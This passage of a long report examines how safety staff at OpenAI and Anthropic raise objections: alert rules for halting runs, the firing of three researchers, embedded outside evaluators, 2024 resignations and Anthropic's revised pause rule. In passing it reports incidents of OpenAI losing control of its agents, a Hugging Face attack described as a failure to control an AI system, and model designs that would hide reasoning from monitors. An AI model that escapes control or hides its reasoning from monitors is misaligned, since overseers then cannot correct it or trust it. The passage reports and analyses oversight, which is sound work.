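Those August rules also gave staff the more immediate power to pause activity without first persuading an executive. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, however, the run continued for two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff stopped the run about two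 hours late.

OpenAI has proposed that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Stopping a run would then depend less on staff persuading executives to interrupt it, as the two employees had to do. But on 20 September a reviewer did acknowledge the alert, and the confusion came afterwards, so this rule would not have been enough.

By November OpenAI could also stop a run much faster. It had built a system called Control Room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This helps safety staff only if they are allowed to give the instruction.

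The requirements that OpenAI described on 18 November cover more of a model's life. They include a safety review at each stage, safety cases, and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The company acknowledged that they "slow the pace of model releases". In September, OpenAI had also described a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider use inside the company, and clearer rules on when to escalate concerns.

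A compulsory review helps an objector because the model cannot move on until the review is complete, so she no longer has to persuade a busy executive to look at the question. But requiring a review does not give the reviewer the power to say no, and OpenAI's leaders can still decide how much evidence is enough. The requirements did not prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra the day before it described them.

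None of these measures fits the two employees' situation very well. The 30-minute rule depends on the monitoring system raising an alert, and they were complaining that the monitoring was inadequate. An employee with the same worry today could take it to a manager who holds a veto, if OpenAI adopts that part of its proposal. Otherwise she would still have to write to executives, as those two did, with no assurance of a better reply.

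## The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three of its safety staff. Like the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring, they had raised concerns inside the company, but they also dealt regularly with outside researchers. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The three say they acted in good faith, and Balesni calls the company's explanation a pretext.

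### What they had asked for

Korbak and Balesni wanted AI companies to keep models' chains of thought readable. People or software can then monitor this written reasoning for signs that a model is deceiving someone or planning something it should not do.

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, the two men led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Their co-authors included Wang and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that by summer 2026 some AI company staff were discussing new model architectures (internal designs) that could let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Such a model might perform better, but a monitor would have less of its reasoning to read.

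Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, neither of whom the newspaper names.

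He had therefore put his case in writing and taken it to the top of the company. He was not appealing a particular decision, though, and he understood that senior people supported the work. OpenAI has since said that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, which is vaguer than a promise to avoid certain designs.

Korbak's main dispute was over outside investigators. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical contact for METR. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

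Wang was a programme manager who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. She had publicly supported slowing down AI development.

OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open criticism from its safety staff. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team said it suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read his Signal messages with the three. Some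 of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 9 October, in a note from its research leaders (reprinted in full in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In replies to reporters, the company also claimed that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) and that each researcher had violated policies more than once (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The researchers replied in social media posts, interviews and an open letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

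| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information, and there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter describes | They followed the working norms of the time and never received a written explanation |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason for the firings | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages. Korbak calls such messages a "basic security best practice" |
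| Talking to outsiders | The misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it |
| The executive's email | OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |
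| The leak to The Information | OpenAI's statement of 9 October does not accuse them of it | All three deny it, and so does Greenblatt |
| Safety advocacy | OpenAI says it does not fire people for raising concerns and forgives good-faith mistakes | Balesni says OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |

OpenAI has not said which information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, when this happened or which policies it broke. The company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies and the circumstances, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. It says it prefers to keep employment matters private. There can be good legal reasons for that, but it means outsiders cannot check the accusation.

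The researchers have not proved their account either. Their letter describes Balesni's consultations with his managers and Wang's requests to the IT department, but does not reproduce any of the messages. The Signal chats might have shown whether anyone passed on a secret, but neither side can use them as evidence if they have disappeared.

Wang's case is the hardest to explain as punishment for talking to outsiders. She says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, an accusation unrelated to METR. If OpenAI did not object to the access itself, its complaint must be about how she used it. She admits to opening one sensitive email by accident. OpenAI's email records could probably show whether she opened others, but the company has not released them.

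OpenAI's security team also questioned other employees, but the Journal does not report that OpenAI fired any of them. The investigators may have found something worse about these three, or the company may have singled out its most persistent critics. The three may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have forgiven somebody less troublesome for breaking. Neither side has published anything that rules out any of these explanations.

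In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Amber Scorah and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing so. The timing does look bad for OpenAI, but the article omits the company's claim that the misconduct went further. All three writers are also advocates for whistleblowers.

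### The letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies

The researchers published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council, a third body they regarded as responsible for overseeing safety. They did not ask for their jobs back.

They first asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside safety evaluators into the company, and not to use the firings as an excuse to end or narrow its work with METR. They also wanted OpenAI and its competitors to avoid developments that would make models still harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring. Finally, they asked OpenAI to publicly reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

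A research leader responded to the letter in a staff memo on 7 October, writing that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The researchers had not yet made the letter public. The statement of 9 October repeated much of the memo and promised details of new agreements with outside assessors within weeks. Wang replied, "Let's see how that pans out." No answer from the SSC, the SAG or the Mission Advisory Council had become public by December.

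The researchers had written to people outside their own management, including directors who could reverse a company decision, but research leaders replied instead. The SSC's proceedings are confidential, so it may have looked into the matter privately. However, employees considering an appeal to it have no public sign that it did.

By firing the three researchers, OpenAI also prevented them from resigning in protest. Their letter probably attracted as much attention as three resignations would have, but they no longer had any work or knowledge to withhold from the company if it ignored them.

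### Outside evaluators as a way around management

A tester whose manager has dismissed her finding could also take it to an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside the company with access to its staff, models or records. The evaluator could investigate the finding and publish the result. Braithwaite's mine safety directors used government inspectors in much the same way, but those inspectors had legal powers, while an embedded evaluator is there by agreement with the company.

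OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The groups that tested GPT-5 checked, among other things, whether it could deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or work for long periods on its own. Tests like these can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether a manager ignored a warning about it.

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had committed to embedding evaluators, Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for them a great idea and promised that OpenAI would provide it too. OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents, as Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary.

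Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators could see that information and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out most of the terms, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds what Anthropic tells its staff.

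OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published the most detailed terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains its rules on talking to staff.

| | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo |
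|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two, accompanied on site | Six, with company laptops and office space | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records |
| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment | Employees on an approved list. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
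| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own findings, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | Only in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them publicly | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain the effect |

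METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. Under those terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic seems to have given up some control during the negotiations. Reuters had reported only days earlier that both companies wanted considerable power over what evaluators could publish. But Anthropic still keeps model architecture secret from METR, and this was the subject that had most worried Balesni. METR can presumably test whether a model's reasoning is readable, but it would have more difficulty warning that Anthropic was planning a design that would make the reasoning unreadable.

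An Anthropic employee with a concern can talk to METR much as she would to a colleague. But if an OpenAI employee is not on Apollo's approved list, the company will learn that she has approached the assessors before they can discuss her concern properly. That might well deter someone who has just lost an argument with her manager.

Even if she is on the list, Apollo cannot publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The assessors could still use her information to decide which records to examine. That might be enough if she knew of a particular failed test, but it would be less useful if her evidence was a conversation in which an executive had dismissed her warning.

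### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retract. Balesni says in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but critics without one made similar complaints.

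Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She argued that staff can point evaluators to problems they would not think to look for. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

The assessors' tasks are also narrow:

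- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.
- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
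- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz points out that none of these assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. If a tester thought an executive had broken the *Preparedness Framework*, her complaint could therefore be outside every assessor's scope.

This is not employee-like access in the ordinary sense, because an employee can talk to her co-workers without asking the company first. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that OpenAI could have offered more, although Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access than METR.

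There is still a reasonable case for OpenAI's programme as a first phase. Its spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. An evaluator who took a secret to a competitor could do real damage, so OpenAI had some reason to begin with short, limited projects. The assessors will also have access that outsiders normally lack, including to source code and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027. It would cover how test results affect release decisions, which is much closer to what an overruled tester would want an outsider to examine.

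The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. But OpenAI chose METR as an assessor and signed a new agreement with it, even though METR had by then hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of the leak. OpenAI also chose Apollo, which Balesni had helped to found. However, the researchers had also warned that OpenAI might give auditors much narrower access, and the terms confirm much of that warning.

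Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements partly because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but they may have been less voluntary than he suggests. The company linked them to its commitments under a White House accord, and California had just sued it over incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

None of these agreements lets an evaluator postpone a launch. An evaluator can embarrass a company, but a report that takes four months comes too late for a tester with two weeks left. The companies also choose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement, so an evaluator who wants to return has some of the same reasons for caution as an employee.

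### Whether staff became afraid to speak

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote in a post, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that anyone who did either "could be next, without being told why". Both are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company. OpenAI says its staff argue about safety every day, often in highly critical terms, but it has not published evidence for that either.

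Mowshowitz noticed that no current employees had commented on the firings. They may have been afraid, following legal advice, or too unfamiliar with the case to take a side. Employees who were afraid to speak would be unlikely to tell a reporter so under their own names, so the lack of named witnesses is only weak evidence against a chilling effect.

OpenAI could compare how many concerns its staff raised through internal channels before and after 1 October. A fall might mean that people were afraid to speak up, or that the company had fixed some of the problems they used to complain about. An anonymous survey by an outside group would be more useful, especially if it asked whether people had kept a particular concern to themselves. But it could not show how much had changed without a similar survey from before the firings.

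The firings could have frightened people even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Colleagues don't know exactly what the three did, so they can't tell what to avoid, and their safest course is to have as little contact with outsiders as possible. The fear could also affect disputes that never leave the company. In the earlier worked example, the researcher's influence depended on the executive expecting her to persist after he refused her advice. If he believes she now fears for her job, he can ignore her more easily.

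OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing the three cases by publishing the rules requested in the letter. Mowshowitz considered such rules an important early test of the company's response. The November agreements include some of these rules, but only for the four assessors. An employee in Balesni's position could not learn from them whether he was allowed to discuss a safety proposal with a researcher at another organisation, or which app he could use to do it.

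## Resignations from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

Several of OpenAI's safety staff resigned in 2024, two years before the company fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Two of those who resigned, Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly criticised the company's leaders. In the week after Leike left, OpenAI dropped contract terms that had kept former employees quiet. The departures had no visible effect on the model it had just launched, and Leike's team never got the computing power that OpenAI had promised.

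### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises the Post's account. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

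Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024) reports that a representative of the preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, conceded that the schedule was tight but said a week was enough to complete the tests. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, a spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

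Both sides may be right, since the team could have finished every test and still had no time to repeat one or think about an odd result. The party is weak evidence of recklessness, because companies plan launches in advance, but it would have made asking for a delay more awkward. The best-known harm from GPT-4o came from its sycophancy, which tests for catastrophic risks were not designed to measure, so a longer round of the same tests would probably not have prevented it.

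Leike left OpenAI in the week it launched GPT-4o, but his public criticism did not mention that model. His dispute with the company was mainly about resources for research on future models.

### The promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Leike, the head of alignment. At the time, developers aligned models largely by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer tell whether an answer was good.

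The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher, then run it on a huge scale to do the remaining research. To get that far, it would have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its tests caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". (Compute is computing power.)

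The team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to six people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reviewed each team's chip budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's extra requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

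One of the six said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. The table shows three interpretations this person described. The table assumes that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading of the promise | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 20 |
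| 20% in all, mostly at the end | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 |

An April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, puts the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at between 1 and 2 per cent, based on interviews with four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

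That share was of OpenAI's total computing power, which had presumably grown since July 2023. If it had doubled, the team was getting 2 to 4 of the table's units a year, still less than the second reading requires. Under the third reading, OpenAI could have said that it would catch up by 2027. It could also have pointed out that it had pledged the computing power to superintelligence alignment, a problem it expected many teams to work on. But when Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. That makes it hard to believe OpenAI was planning to catch up.

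Leike had therefore tried the middle steps of escalation. He asked for chips, and when executives refused, he appealed to one of the most senior among them. The New Yorker estimated that the full 20 per cent could have been worth more than a billion dollars. An executive who considered only the company's commercial interest would have provided that much only if losing Leike and his colleagues seemed likely to cost the company more.

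### Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo leave

Sutskever had not returned to work since November 2023, when he voted with other directors to remove Sam Altman and then publicly regretted it. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five of the six thought the computing shortage had worsened after that November, while the sixth said it had existed from the start.

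Both team leaders announced their departures in the week of the GPT-4o launch. Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI's future, and Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*. On Friday 17 May, the day after his last day at work, Leike wrote in a series of posts that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's main priorities for some time, and they had reached a "breaking point", as Editor & Publisher reports. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in recent months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

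Leike criticized OpenAI publicly when he resigned, combining what Hirschman called exit and voice. Sutskever, who was better known, left without making a complaint that critics could quote.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They wanted more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories about controlling future ones. In the parts of their reply that Kahn quotes, they did not commit to the 20 per cent. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other research groups.

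Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had resigned in April. He told Vox, a news site, that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI) responsibly. OpenAI uses that term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

### What it cost to speak

Vox's Kelsey Piper explained in May 2024 why former OpenAI employees said so little about the company. Willison reproduces the main passage of her report. OpenAI had departing staff sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, they could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many were probably worth millions of dollars.

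They had about a week to decide whether to sign. Kokotajlo refused, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk, according to Time. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual," Business Insider reports.

Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. According to Gizmodo, leaked documents that Vox published the following Wednesday showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company the power to take back former employees' vested equity. Altman may have signed without reading the relevant clause, since chief executives sign many long documents, but he is still responsible for it.

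He and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting that same day, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes. On Thursday OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from the ban. According to CNBC's report on the memo, which NBC Los Angeles ran, OpenAI did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them.

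The threat of losing shares made it more costly for a researcher to resign in protest, so executives had less reason to expect a protest resignation. If OpenAI really never took anyone's shares, the threat worked without being carried out, like Ayres and Braithwaite's "benign big gun", except that the company held it rather than a regulator.

OpenAI's release of former staff made it easier to leave publicly, but people who leave can still worry about their shares. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company. He could not yet sell his vested OpenAI shares, which made up a "huge proportion" of his wealth, and he was anxious about what would happen to them. Ho did not say that the company had threatened him, but someone whose savings depend on OpenAI's success has a reason not to damage its reputation, even if no contract forbids it.

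### What changed after they left

OpenAI's reversal on the exit terms is the clearest change, but the resignations only partly caused it. The two team leaders had left with little explanation, which led reporters to ask why former staff were so quiet. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign showed how much the company valued silence. Piper then obtained the documents, and complaints reached executives from current employees, who would one day have faced the same terms themselves. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping the terms, since it said it had never enforced the threat. The computing pledge, by contrast, mattered directly to a team of about 25 people and would have been very expensive to keep.

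It is less certain whether the resignations affected OpenAI's governance. Later in May, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter to its board, but neither step gave safety researchers more computing power. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the criticism, though it may already have been planning both steps.

GPT-4o stayed on the market, and Willison recorded its "surprise deprecation" for ordinary ChatGPT users only in August 2025. The resignations came too late to affect its launch, and employees' complaints about its tests became public only two months after its release. A White House spokeswoman told the Washington Post that President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments on safety testing, but the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* points out that the companies themselves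 were responsible for making sure they did.

OpenAI had also lost many of the people most likely to object to its next launch. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He had left the company four months earlier, and OpenAI did not publish its own figure. The estimate also depends on whom he counted, because Kahn put the Superalignment team alone at about 25. But it is plausible, because Goldman names eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another co-founder. With Kokotajlo, that makes 11 of the roughly 14 departures his figures imply.

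Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, but he thought people were "individually giving up" rather than acting together, which would have made their departures less effective as a protest. Fourteen people who threaten to leave on the same day can ask executives to change a policy in return for staying. They lose that bargaining power if they leave separately over several months.

OpenAI could also replace the staff who resigned fairly easily. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that most employees seemed content and that jobs at the company were still in great demand. Korbak and Balesni, for example, joined after the 2024 departures. OpenAI therefore rebuilt some of its staff's capacity to object to executives' decisions, though new recruits start without a co-founder's influence.

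### The arguments for leaving and for staying

Leike said he left because he could no longer get enough computing power to properly do the research he had joined OpenAI to do. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues had set a precedent for continuing elsewhere when they left OpenAI in 2020 after disputes with Altman and founded Anthropic.

Kokotajlo thought staying could change a person's judgement. He told Goldman that people at a company base their idea of a reasonable view on what the majority thinks and on their own incentives, so they tend to conclude that their company winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity. He also believed OpenAI was marginalizing safety researchers and that its communications and lobbying staff had too much influence over which research it published. He had begun to think about leaving before November 2023 and wished he had left then.

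After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo could criticise it openly. In 2024 he signed a public letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks. He and William Saunders, another former employee, also wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. They said that OpenAI's objections did "not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill that September.

Altman and Brockman's reply contains the best argument for staying. If safety depends on testing real models as the company builds them, researchers need to work close to those models. Moving the Superalignment researchers into the main research organisation might have helped. Holmes was open to this possibility in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, although he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Kokotajlo himself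 said some of those who remained could work on similar projects in their new teams, and he felt his own time at OpenAI had probably done some good.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described his colleagues there as earnest and "dead serious" about getting AI right. He acknowledged in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had mostly met people interested in safety, and he left open whether good intentions could survive bad incentives.

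Some prominent researchers thought little was at stake. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the alleged threat to humanity overhyped and AGI decades away. That view became harder to defend after the Hugging Face attack. The attack was a failure to control an AI system, the general problem the Superalignment team had worked on, though it was nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

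The events of 2026 give some support to both staying and resigning. Researchers who were still at OpenAI flagged the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the company shelved it, which nobody outside could have done. But executives had rejected the two employees' warnings about monitoring, and OpenAI later fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Altman and Brockman had promised "world-class security" in their reply to Leike, and employees who stayed because of that promise had reason to feel let down.

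A threat to leave can work better than a resignation if it comes early enough. In OpenAI's first years, its executives discussed getting national governments to compete to fund the company. Brockman says he was not serious. According to the New Yorker article, the executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, said Altman had always given more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of causing a war. The employees spoke up before the company had acted on the plan, when it could still drop the idea with little loss.

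The Superalignment pledge may also have come from OpenAI's wish to keep its staff. Leike told the New Yorker that creating the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, he and his colleagues had the most leverage in mid-2023, before they had agreed to stay. They could have asked for a fixed number of chips each quarter and an agreed way to verify delivery. OpenAI might still have broken that promise, but Leike would have known within three months instead of spending most of a year arguing about what 20 per cent meant.

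## Anthropic's changed pause rule and its dissenters

Leike's team at OpenAI had relied on a poorly defined promise of computing power. Anthropic's safety staff had a more specific promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to a British government initiative, called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

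### From a promise to a recommendation

The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which include protection against theft of the model and software that blocks dangerous answers. Anthropic switched these on in May 2025. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

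| Version | Operative words | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if Anthropic cannot meet the required level | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards |
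| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations |

Both situations in the 2026 version involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

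Neither promise would apply in a close race against even one careless competitor. A safety researcher would most need a rule then, because her executives would be most afraid of falling behind.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing while other developers carried on could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told the magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

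Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

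Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required a very damaging pause. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove it.

Like Braithwaite's broadcasting regulator, Anthropic had a penalty too drastic to use easily, and it would have had to impose that penalty on itself. A tester who reported that a model had crossed a threshold would have given her employer a reason to stop work, perhaps for years, so executives would have had a strong incentive to find fault with her tests.

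Yet the old policy had helped safety staff get work done. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work depended on many busy teams, and because of the policy, they all knew it was a company goal. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public update.

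Karnofsky thinks public goals can have the same effect without the threat of a pause. The new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" targets, and he expects missing one to embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. Staff debated whether that would be enough, and he considers the question open.

### The objections

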